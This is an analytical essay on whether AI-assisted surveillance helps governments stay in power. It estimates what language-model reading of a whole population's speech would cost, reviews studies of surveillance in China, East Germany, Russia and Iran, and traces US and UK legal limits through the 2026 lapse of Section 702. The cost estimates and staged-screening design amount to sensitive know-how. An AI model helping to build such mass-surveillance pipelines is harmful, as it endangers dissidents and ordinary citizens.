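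The 60 per cent figure applies only to these 55 requests, which Hussain had not chosen as a representative sample. One person judged the answers, and nobody built the systems to test them. The study also did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search. Hussain accepts that much of the information is probably available elsewhere, but argues that ChatGPT brings it together and adapts it to the user's situation. This would help a small police force more than an intelligence agency that already employs engineers. Many of the designs are also dual-use, since a shop and a secret police force can need much the same camera software.

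### What governments are known to have tried

Agencies were automating some analysis well before language models could read documents. The NSA's SKYNET programme, unrelated to the Chinese camera network, used the phone metadata of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate who might have links to terrorists. Metadata suits this kind of software because it is already organised in columns, but until recently people had to read unstructured text such as letters, chats and informers' reports.

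The most direct evidence from an AI developer is a threat report that OpenAI published in February 2025. According to Hussain's summary, OpenAI had banned accounts that it attributed to China. Their users were working on a tool to monitor social media for human rights demonstrations and report its findings to the Chinese authorities. They used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code, write sales material, translate announcements of protests and analyse screenshots of announcements about Uyghur rights protests.

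These users clearly wanted AI to do the work of analysts and programmers, but how far they succeeded is less clear. Sellers tend to exaggerate in their sales material, and OpenAI's ban does not prove that any Chinese agency bought the tool or used it to find a protester. OpenAI could also see only what people typed into its own product. Many Chinese authorities download DeepSeek's models and run them themselves, and a developer cannot see what users do with a model run this way.

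American agencies have also sought language models for intelligence work. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher cite a New York Times report that Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The company balked at a request to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans. The request shows that officials wanted this capability, but not that they had used it or that it would have worked. According to press investigations that Hussain cites, Palantir's Maven system, which the US military uses, has incorporated a language model to search and summarise intelligence reports.

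None of these cases includes a count of analysts before and after AI was introduced. The closest evidence is the Anhui prosecutors' own claim that AI saved them time on some cases. Critics told Bang and Gallagher that language models allow surveillance at a previously impossible scale and speed, and Amodei has made a similar argument. The measured cost of deanonymisation makes this plausible, but an experiment on people who willingly overshared is very different from the work of a security service.

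### What it would cost to read everyone's words

A simple calculation shows why the price of analysis matters. AI companies charge by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose each person in a country of 100 million produces 13,000 tokens a day, and a model processes them for $2 per million tokens. In English, 13,000 tokens is about 10,000 words, or roughly an hour of speech.

One person then produces about 4.7 million tokens a year, which cost about $9.50 for the model to process. For the whole country, the cost is about $950 million a year. This total is proportional to both assumptions. At 20 cents per million tokens it would be $95 million, and at $10 it would be $4.7 billion.

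People could not do this at any realistic price. At 250 words a minute, reading 10,000 words takes 40 minutes, so the country would need 8.3 million readers working eight-hour shifts every day. At $10,000 a year each, they would cost $83 billion annually. A secret police force with the Stasi's ratio of staff to population would have only about 556,000 full-time employees. AI could therefore let a government read everyone's words, which the Stasi could never do.

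A government could save more by copying the staged search that Lermen and colleagues used. A model costing 20 cents per million tokens could read everything for $95 million, and a model costing $10 per million could reread the most suspicious 1 per cent for another $47 million. But the expensive model would never process anything that the cheap one failed to flag.

### What the price leaves out

The estimate covers only the cost of reading text that the government already has. Some of the costs it leaves out are easy to approximate, again with assumed prices.

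| Extra work | Assumption | Added cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing an hour of speech a day | 10 cents an hour | $36.50 |
| Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning a day | $10 per million tokens | $7.30 |
| Rereading the previous 30 days every day | $2 per million tokens | $285 |

Transcription alone could cost almost four times as much as reading. Output adds less to the cost, but a government that limited it to save money would probably get worse results. In the LinkedIn test, letting the final model reason longer raised the share of accounts it found from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent, at 99 per cent precision.

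Rereading earlier records is the largest cost, but it is necessary because a model that sees only one day at a time cannot detect that a man has stopped calling his brother. Summaries would be far cheaper to reread than the full text, but their designers must decide in advance what might matter. Stasi staff faced a similar choice when deciding what to put on an index card. Comparing each person with everyone else would add to the cost.

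Access can't be priced in the same way, because encryption or an uncooperative company can block it no matter how much the government spends. The government needs readable messages and microphones close enough to hear conversations. It also needs people to install and repair the equipment.

Checking for errors uses up some of the labour that AI saves. If the model flags one person in a thousand each day, a country of 100 million has 100,000 alerts to check. At half an hour each, that takes 6,250 officers working eight-hour shifts. That is far fewer than 8.3 million readers, but half an hour is hardly enough to interview someone, and most of the alerts will be wrong if real threats are rare. If the model flags one person in a hundred, the same checks take 62,500 officers.

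### Which steps have become cheap

AI has reduced the cost of analysis most, especially the cost of reading, translating, summarising and searching large amounts of text. Even with transcription and written reasoning included, the estimated cost is about $53 per person per year, which a rich state could afford. However, the experiments tested only whether software could work out who somebody was, so they do not show that prediction would also be cheap.

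Linking has become easier where the clues are in ordinary writing. The 45.1 per cent recall is a large advance on 0.1 per cent, even if careful people would be harder to find. Language models may help less with official databases. Nobody has shown that one could have matched the immigration and tax records that the IRS failed to match, possibly because addresses were missing or outdated.

Collection has changed much less, because most data still comes from phones, cameras, companies and people. AI may make existing data easier to steal. Hussain cites a reported campaign in which someone used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to break into Mexican government systems and take data on more than 100 million people. That account comes from testimony by an advocacy group, and even if it is accurate, the attacker took data the government already had.

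Deciding what to do about a person is still difficult, and more information does not always help. Booß gives the example of Anis Amri, who drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016 and killed 12 people. The authorities already had signs that he was dangerous and had watched him for two and a half months, but they stopped because they took him for a small-time drug dealer. At the G20 summit in Hamburg, the authorities withdrew press accreditation from more than 30 journalists, relying partly on mistaken entries and suspicions that had long been disproved. An AI system might have assembled either file faster, but it could have repeated the mistakes in the Hamburg records.

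AI has so far done least for enforcement. Officers still have to find people, arrest them and guard the prisons, and lower token prices don't make that work cheaper. A government that relied on AI could employ far fewer people to read surveillance material than the Stasi's methods would require, but it could need more police if AI produced a longer list of suspects.

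## Whether surveillance keeps rulers in power

Surveillance can keep a ruler in power only if it protects him from whatever would otherwise remove him. Coups used to be the most common way dictatorships fell. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) counts 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third of them to coups and 16 per cent to protests. Between 2001 and 2017, coups caused only about 9 per cent of the falls, while protests caused 23 per cent, the same share as elections. Watching crowds and organisers has therefore become more useful to a dictatorship than it was during the Cold War.

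These figures count whole regimes, which often outlast their leaders. Yoo and Moon (2025) point out in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that most authoritarian leaders lose office to insiders, and they think research on digital repression has focused too much on the general public. The main studies of surveillance do mostly concern protesters and activists, and they offer little evidence on the quiet sceptics inside a ruling party, whom Caplan considered the greater threat.

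### Why simple comparisons mislead

Rulers who expect trouble have more reason to buy surveillance equipment. Suppose one town has ten protests, its police buy cameras, and it has eight protests the next year. A second town buys nothing and has two protests in both years. A researcher who compares the towns in the second year might conclude that cameras cause protests. A researcher who compares the first town with its own past might conclude that cameras prevented two. Both conclusions could be wrong, because without cameras the first town might have had five protests or fifteen.

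This *selection problem* also affects comparisons between countries. North Korea has a very high level of digital repression and a very durable government, but the Kim family had already ruled for half a century by 2000, when the data on digital repression begin. Researchers therefore look for cases where surveillance was introduced for reasons unrelated to local unrest, or where unrest had a cause unrelated to surveillance.

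### Arrests in Chinese counties

Xu (2020) theorizes in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to spend money on everyone, so that at least the mildly unhappy don't protest. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the ruler can save money by jailing them and spending less on everyone else. Better surveillance should then lead to more arrests and fewer public services.

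Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, which connected Chinese police databases. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted his local police, who sent officers to stop him. About 40 prefectures, each containing several counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu used budgets from 1994 to 2007 for roughly 2,860 counties to measure how much security spending changed in each group, then subtracted one change from the other. This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes any trend that both groups share. Spending rose 11.6 per cent more in the early group. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending the year before, put the difference at 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits.

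To study arrests, Xu used a later phase in which 660 pilot counties received linked street cameras in three waves, finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Between 2006 and 2017, the cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13. This nearly doubled the number but amounted to only about 66 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. Hospital beds and farm output also grew more slowly in these counties and were 2.4 to 12 per cent lower than Xu would otherwise have expected.

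The result for arrests is more convincing than the one for spending. The police ministry spread the pilots fairly evenly across the provinces to demonstrate the system, and counties with more political arrests in the past were no more likely to get one. For spending, Xu identified the 40 early prefectures from a list of awards for good work on the project. Police forces that win awards may also be good at obtaining money, and a new computer system costs money to run even if it leads to no arrests.

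By 2017, pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have jailed most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from the system, but could not test either explanation. The first would support the fear that surveillance can keep rulers in power permanently, while the second would support those who doubt it. Xu also did not measure whether the arrests reduced protests.

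### Facial recognition and unrest

For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sales by facial-recognition companies. Police bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation, here about 18 incidents) led to a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts.

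Comparing places that had bought more facial recognition with places that had bought less would run into this selection problem, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Thunder and rain affect whether people gather, and the police do not control them. The researchers identified which local weather made unrest more likely when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same weather had a smaller effect where the police already owned more facial recognition.

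| One standard deviation more of | Reduction in the effect of weather that favours unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by police | 25% |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 62% |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals | 5%, possibly chance |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1%, possibly chance |

The last two rows are checks on other explanations. Purchases by hospitals and schools barely reduced the effect of weather on unrest, though they should have reduced it if well-run places both bought more technology and had calmer populations. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest. Police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition technology, and more of their recruits worked at desks, which is some evidence that the technology replaced patrol officers.

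The evidence supports the claim that facial recognition limited surges in unrest, which is narrower than Beraja's claim that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest", quoted by Dizikes (2023) in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more police facial recognition was associated with 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, which is almost nothing. Facial recognition combined with cameras was associated with more unrest in such quarters, perhaps because authorities in troubled places buy both. The 25 per cent estimate is also uncertain, because in two of the four versions that the paper reports, it meets only a looser standard for ruling out chance than researchers normally use.

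The data have weaknesses too. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues identified contracts mainly by seller, and some of the sellers mostly make hardware. Police who bought more facial recognition may also have tightened control in other ways at the same time, although the result hardly changed when the researchers accounted for police hiring. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and their results cannot show whether the Communist Party would have been in danger without it.

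### Whether dictatorships last longer

Frantz and colleagues come closest to testing whether surveillance keeps rulers in power. They studied dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 using an index of digital repression, which they built from experts' ratings of six government practices: monitoring social media, censoring it, shutting it down, shutting down the internet, filtering websites, and providing state-controlled alternatives to social media. Only monitoring is surveillance, and the index leaves out street cameras and phone tracking. Governments that monitor social media usually do the other five too, so the index cannot isolate the effect of monitoring.

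When dictatorships increased digital repression, their risk of protest fell the following year. In Cambodia, thousands protested after a fraudulent election in 2013. The government briefly blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and created a "Cyber War Team" to watch for opposition online. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force against the protesters, and that alone might explain the decline.

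Dictatorships with more digital repression tended to last longer, but the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance. Regimes fall too rarely for 17 years of data to show whether digital repression has an effect. Suppose 40 dictatorships use heavy surveillance and 40 do not, and each one that falls is replaced by another in the same group. If 4 per cent of those without heavy surveillance fall each year, about 27 will fall over 17 years. If heavy surveillance cuts the risk by a quarter, about 20 will fall in the other group. Chance could easily produce a gap of seven, so even a valuable benefit to rulers would be hard to detect.

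According to Democracy Digest, the same three researchers also found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but has lasted nearly 25 since, as digital tools spread. However, coups became less common over the same period, and the weakest dictatorships may already have fallen by 2000, leaving the sturdier ones to raise the average.

A lack of protest is also hard to interpret. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Dragu and Lupu, 2022) uses a mathematical model in which activists and governments each anticipate how the other will use new technology. The model predicts that governments will increasingly stop opposition before it forms. The paper gives the example of Egypt, where social media helped protesters bring down Hosni Mubarak in 2011. The later government of Abdel Fattah el-Sisi watched the internet much more closely and had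 faced no comparable movement. But Sisi's security forces had also killed hundreds of protesters in 2013, which could deter people from protesting even without online surveillance.

Dragu and Lupu suggest that better prevention may be one reason torture and political killings have declined worldwide. But Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships that increased digital repression also relied more on torture and imprisonment. If they are right, surveillance mostly helps governments choose their victims and does not reduce state violence.

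All this evidence predates the language models that can match anonymous accounts to real people. The data used by Xu and by Frantz and colleagues end in 2017, and the data used by Beraja and colleagues end in 2020. Among newer studies, Yoo and Moon examine how rulers use online disinformation against elite rivals, and two Chinese studies from 2025 examine compliance and resistance among citizens. None of the three tests whether language models help a ruler stay in office.

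### East Germany in 1989

East Germany is the usual example of a government that fell despite dense surveillance. In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, including a hard core of about 60, so it knew about the organised opposition. Over the following months Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled a large force to stop them, but nobody ordered it to shoot. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

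Most of the marchers did not belong to any group that the Stasi could have broken up beforehand. As in Kuran's account of revolutions, many probably did not know they would march until they saw others doing it, so even a better system for reading letters would have had trouble predicting the march. By the evening of 9 October, the authorities knew the crowd was there, but they lacked the will to attack it. Mikhail Gorbachev had also made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the East German government as they had in 1953.

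This supports Jedlitschka's view that the leaders failed to act on what they knew. Surveillance may still have helped the government survive the previous 40 years. But communist governments with much smaller secret police forces fell within months of East Germany's, so the loss of Soviet protection probably mattered more than how closely each had watched its people. Amodei's obedient AI soldiers might have changed the outcome in Leipzig, but AI that only read more letters probably would not have.

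### Health codes and the protests of 2022

During the Covid pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a green, yellow or red code on their phones, which could determine whether they could travel, enter a public place or leave home. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, and depositors planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Many found that their codes had turned red. City investigators later said that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the city punished five of the officials.

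The banks' problems had already left depositors angry and with a known reason to travel, so the officials did not have to predict who would protest. Even so, they only delayed the protest. Depositors gathered in Zhengzhou that July, and the demonstration ended in violence. The misuse of the codes also became a national scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian think such episodes damage a government, because people see that officials can manipulate a supposedly neutral system for their own convenience.

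In October 2022 a protester hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge that attacked the surveillance state and called for the removal of the "dictator". The next month a fire killed at least ten people in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims. Crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to show dissent without forbidden words. Eight months earlier, Dragu and Lupu had described most Chinese protests as small, short-lived and directed at local officials, and attributed this to prevention.

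The police identified some participants afterwards and detained or pressured them, but had not stopped the protests from spreading. It is less clear whether the leaders had failed to notice the anger or had noticed it and kept the lockdowns anyway. Local officials had reasons to report that all was well, but the banners were easy to see. On 7 December the government lifted most of the restrictions, which were also straining the economy.

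Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a systemic failure. Surveillance did fail to prevent the protests, but a ruler who can still make concessions does not need it to prevent every protest. The Communist Party gave up an unpopular policy, punished some of the people who had opposed it, and remained securely in power.

### Facial recognition in Moscow and Tehran

In 2019 the activist Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The metro's surveillance system identified him, and police arrested him a week after the ride. A court fined him 20,000 roubles. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It could still hear the case because the events took place before Russia left its jurisdiction in September 2022. The ruling is a precedent for the court's remaining member states,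 but it did not restrain the Moscow police.

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and reported in March 2023 that surveillance cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine, police also used the cameras to detain known activists in the metro before they could demonstrate. It is unknown how much the surveillance helped the government survive, because Russia also introduced long prison sentences for criticising the war, and many opponents left the country. The most direct armed challenge to Vladimir Putin came in June 2023 from an insider, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who sent his private army towards Moscow, a threat that metro cameras could not stop.

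In Iran, cameras did not stop women from breaking the dress code, and they did not prevent mass protests in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe these as the largest protests since the 1979 revolution, with millions of people taking part across all 31 provinces. They write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". They give no source for this figure, so it should be read as a claim about the possible scale. The government did not need AI to detect protests this large, and unlike East Germany's leaders, Iran's were willing to kill the protesters.

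The comparison with East Germany suggests that a government's survival in a mass uprising depends more on whether it will use violence, and whether its forces obey, than on what it knows. But these famous cases are a biased sample, because when surveillance stops organisers before they gather a crowd, there is usually no uprising for historians to study.

### What surveillance does to people who never revolt

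Surveillance can harm a society even if it does not save the government. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied East German counties where the Stasi had recruited different numbers of informers. Recruitment depended partly on the Stasi's district offices, so the economists compared otherwise similar neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Long after reunification, people in counties with more informers trusted other people and institutions less. These counties also had lower incomes, more unemployment and fewer self-employed people.

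Cameras and software may not cause the same damage, since much of the harm presumably came from learning that friends and colleagues might be informers. The technology could still make people more careful about what they read and say. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, all legal to read, fell by at least a fifth after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. However, page views can also fall because public interest moves on, and they do not measure what people were willing to say to one another.

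Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that monitoring also makes people obey everyday rules, because they check their own behaviour and know that others are watching. But Chen and Zhan think this effect fades as people in China get used to surveillance and learn what they can get away with. If so, a government that relies on the fear of being watched has to keep punishing people to maintain that fear, and enforcement takes more resources than Bentham's panopticon would suggest.

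Such reminders could reduce support for it. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) ran an experiment with 750 Chinese college students. Those who learned how the government could use social credit for repression supported the system less. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, based on a survey and 50 interviews in ten Chinese localities, also found that people viewed digital control less favourably once they knew about its repressive side, and that their emotions probably played a part. To study whether disapproval turns into resistance, Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed more than 2,000 people about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places.

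These findings suggest that rulers face a conflict, because surveillance deters people only if they know about it but is more popular when they do not know what it is for. A government can partly avoid the conflict by advertising its cameras as protection against crime and keeping quiet about the arrests of activists.

Xu's results for hospital beds and farm output suggest that ordinary citizens may also get less from a government that watches them closely. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same outcome from AI that replaces workers and soldiers. There is a little evidence from the Chinese counties that better information alone can have this effect.

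### Data that would separate cause from effect

A government could provide the cleanest evidence by choosing at random which cities get a new surveillance system first. Unrest could not then influence the order, so any later difference in protests would probably be due to the system. China's pilot counties came fairly close to this, but few governments that fear protest would assign surveillance at random for the sake of research.

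Accidents are a more realistic source of evidence. If a software failure or a late delivery left some cities without facial recognition during a national wave of protests, researchers could compare them with similar cities where it worked. They would need protest counts from sources other than the police and censored newspapers. They would also need to know what else the police had changed, because a city that buys new software may hire more informers in the same year.

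Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure protests in cities, and a government can survive many protests. To measure survival, researchers would need decades of data on many countries, with surveillance recorded separately from censorship and internet shutdowns. Language models have not been in use long enough for such data to exist.

Internal records could show whether officials missed a threat or saw it and did nothing. Historians can check this for East Germany using the Stasi's files, but they have access only because the government fell. Governments that surveillance has helped to save still keep their files closed.

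## Whether laws and courts have restrained surveillance in democracies

Democracies sometimes open their surveillance files while the agencies that made them still operate, so outsiders can check how well legal limits held. The evidence consists mostly of scandals and the reforms that followed, some of which lasted much longer than others. It is skewed because it leaves out abuses that nobody exposed and abuses that rules deterred.

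### Population records in wartime

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident for ordinary administration, listing name, address and religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and the cards made ignoring the order much riskier. In 1941 Amsterdam's statisticians drew the Germans a map with one dot for every ten Jews. The Germans and their helpers killed about three-quarters of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter of those in France.

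The registers were only one reason for the difference. The SS also had more control over the Dutch administration, and the Netherlands bordered no neutral country. But once the occupiers had the cards, no Dutch law could bind them. When members of the resistance bombed Amsterdam's registry in 1943, they destroyed only about 15 per cent of its records. A legal limit would have had to keep religion off the cards before the occupation.

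US law kept individual census answers confidential when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. After the attack, the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by city block, which was legal because the counts contained no names. The counts helped the army plan the removal of about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast. In March 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality rule for the rest of the war. The researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found in 2007 that the Bureau had then given the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area.

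The Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans in 1944. Congress restored the confidentiality of census records in 1947, and in 1988 it apologised and granted survivors $20,000 each. The Census Bureau can still legally share counts without names, and in 2002 and 2003 it gave customs officials figures on where Arab Americans lived.

### American abuses from the 1950s to the 1970s

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a counterintelligence program that used informers, forged letters and planted news stories to disrupt political groups. It first targeted the Communist Party, and later the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from hotel rooms it had bugged, with an anonymous letter that he understood as telling him to kill himself.

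Under SHAMROCK, which a predecessor of the NSA started in 1945, three telegraph companies gave the agency copies of international telegrams without a warrant. By the early 1970s, NSA analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to read. Under MINARET, the NSA searched its intercepts for people on a watch list that included more than a thousand Americans, among them Martin Luther King Jr. and Senator Frank Church.

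COINTELPRO ended because eight activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent its files to newspapers. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the programme within weeks. A court ruling helped end MINARET, the NSA's watch-list programme. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds. The attorney general raised this ruling with the NSA the following year, and the agency dropped the watch list.

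In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on American dissidents. The Senate responded by setting up a committee under Senator Frank Church, which exposed SHAMROCK and documented the other programmes in detail. Its work led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the surveillance court. The government generally has to show this court probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

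The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Critics call it a rubber stamp, while its defenders say that government lawyers withdraw or rewrite weak applications before the judges rule. A more serious failure was that a president could ignore the court. In October 2001 George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some of Americans' international calls and emails without the court's approval. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year. In 2008 Congress granted immunity from lawsuits to the phone companies that had helped, and gave much of this collection a legal basis in the new Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

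### Phone records and FBI searches

The clearest case of disclosure, litigation and legislation together stopping a programme is the end of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Snowden's first leaked document, an order to one phone company, gave its customers proof that the NSA held their records, so a court could hear their case. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the NSA relied on had never authorised the collection. That law was due to expire on 1 June, so Congress had to act to keep any of it. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, and bulk collection stopped that November.

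The more targeted replacement still brought in more than 534 million call records from 40 targets in 2017, though many were duplicates. Phone companies also sent the NSA records it had no right to receive, and in 2018 the agency deleted everything it had collected under the new system. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

Government auditors found much of the FBI's misuse of Section 702 data and reported it to the surveillance court. Citizens for Renewing America (2021), a conservative advocacy group, cites an April 2022 court opinion documenting more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. The FBI had searched for people connected with the 2020 protests against racism and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. In one batch it looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, only a handful of whom had links to foreign influence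 that justified a search. The court found "persistent and widespread violations", according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI tightened its rules and its reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Congress wrote the internal approval rules into law in 2024, but an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. Internal oversight thus achieved some restraint without a leak, but the public learned of most of the violations only in 2023, and FBI agents had used some search tools outside these controls because they did not count that use as searches.

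### Britain before the European court

Snowden's documents also led the campaign group Big Brother Watch and others to bring a case against Britain. In May 2021, almost eight years later, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that bulk interception is not unlawful in itself but needs safeguards from start to finish. It found that Britain had lacked three. A minister approved the warrants instead of an independent body, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior approval for terms linked to a particular person. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material.

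Britain had already replaced the law by then with a 2016 act that requires a senior judge to approve a minister's warrant and gives bulk interception a clear legal basis. One of the European judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought his colleagues should not have accepted bulk interception at all. As with Section 702, exposure brought more supervision and left the practice more firmly established.

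### Why buying data may need no warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Under the *third-party doctrine*, however, someone who voluntarily gives information to a company generally loses that protection. The Supreme Court traces the doctrine to two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a bank customer could not object when the bank gave the government his cheques and deposit slips. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers one robbery suspect had dialled from home. The surveillance court later relied on *Smith* to approve collecting almost everyone's phone records.

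*Carpenter* limited the third-party doctrine in 2018. The justices held that police need a warrant for a week or more of phone-location records, because these records reveal far more than cheques do and people can hardly avoid creating them. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that two hours of data was too little to count, and that Google's users had chosen to switch on Location History. The Court rejected both arguments. Police who can choose any two hours from a complete record have access to all of it, and almost everything people do on a phone involves opting in to something.

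| What officials do | Whether the Constitution requires a warrant |
|---|---|
| Demand a customer's cheques from a bank | No (*Miller*) |
| Demand a list of dialled numbers from a phone company | No (*Smith*) |
| Demand phone-location records from a company | Generally yes, except in emergencies (*Carpenter* and *Chatrie*) |
| Buy phone-location records from a broker | Unsettled |

An agency that buys data can argue that it compelled nobody and that any other customer could have bought the same records. *Location Data*, in the Columbia Law Review, starts from the premise that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate open-market transactions. Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) reports that most of the government bodies it discusses had concluded they could lawfully buy data that the Constitution would otherwise protect, though some disagreed. According to Criminal Legal News'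 *Surveillance for Sale*, courts have not directly decided the question.

The argument against these purchases is that paying for records does not change what they reveal or what the phone's owner expected. The Supreme Court wrote in *Chatrie* that people do not lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". That reasoning seems to apply whether the government buys the records or demands them. The Court also held in 1964 that a hotel clerk cannot consent to a police search of a guest's room, and it is not obvious that paying the clerk would change that. But a judge could treat advertising data differently, because it carries no name and the user accepted an app's terms.

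Statute leaves the same gap, because a 1986 law that restricts what phone and email companies may voluntarily give the government does not cover most data brokers. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for the government to buy data from brokers, but the Senate never voted on it. A new version is part of Senate Bill 4082, according to *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026).

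Even a landmark ruling may do little for the person who wins it. Carpenter's 116-year sentence stood because the police had relied in good faith on a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith.

Lopez expects judges to weaken the new protection gradually, because they usually consider a search only after it has found evidence against a defendant. Google was sometimes stricter than judges. It objected to 3,000 warrants as too broad, and police did not follow up on 2,500 of them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson observed that officers in the Midlothian investigation first asked for more data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. But Google had no legal duty to adopt this policy, and a company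 can change such a policy at any time.

### How Section 702 lapsed in 2026

The 2024 law had renewed Section 702 for only two years. Republican leaders wanted a longer renewal in 2026, but privacy-minded members of their party helped defeat five-year and 18-month versions, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Congress kept the law in force with two short extensions in April.

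| Date in 2026 | Vote |
|---|---|
| 29 April | House passes a renewal to April 2029, by 235 to 191, with an unrelated ban on a government digital currency |
| 30 April | Congress passes a 45-day extension |
| 5 June | Senate refuses to take up the House bill, by 47 to 52 |
| 11 June | House rejects another short extension, by 198 to 218 |

The House bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and allowed prison sentences of up to five years for deliberate misuse. It would not have required a warrant.

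The law expired partly because of opposition to warrantless searches and partly because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, as acting director of national intelligence. Before that, Himes told CNN, the two parties had been "on the cusp" of agreeing an extension (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026), *FISA*). Most Democrats and 19 Republicans voted against the final House extension (Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), *Key US surveillance law expires after Congress fails to agree on extension*). Many of these Democrats had supported the same powers two years earlier but were less willing to leave them with Pulte.

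The law lapsed at the end of 12 June, but collection did not stop. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March, and the statute lets such an approval run its full term. The order is secret, but the Brennan Center calculates that it ends on 17 March 2027. Phone companies worried about their liability after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service points out that the old liability protections still apply to existing orders, and that the court enforced similar orders after an earlier law expired in 2008. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

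What would happen after March is less clear. The Congressional Research Service says that, without a new law, the government would generally have to seek an individual order for each target. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argues that merely applying for new approval would extend the old one until the court ruled. The administration might also bypass Congress. A week before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged it to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

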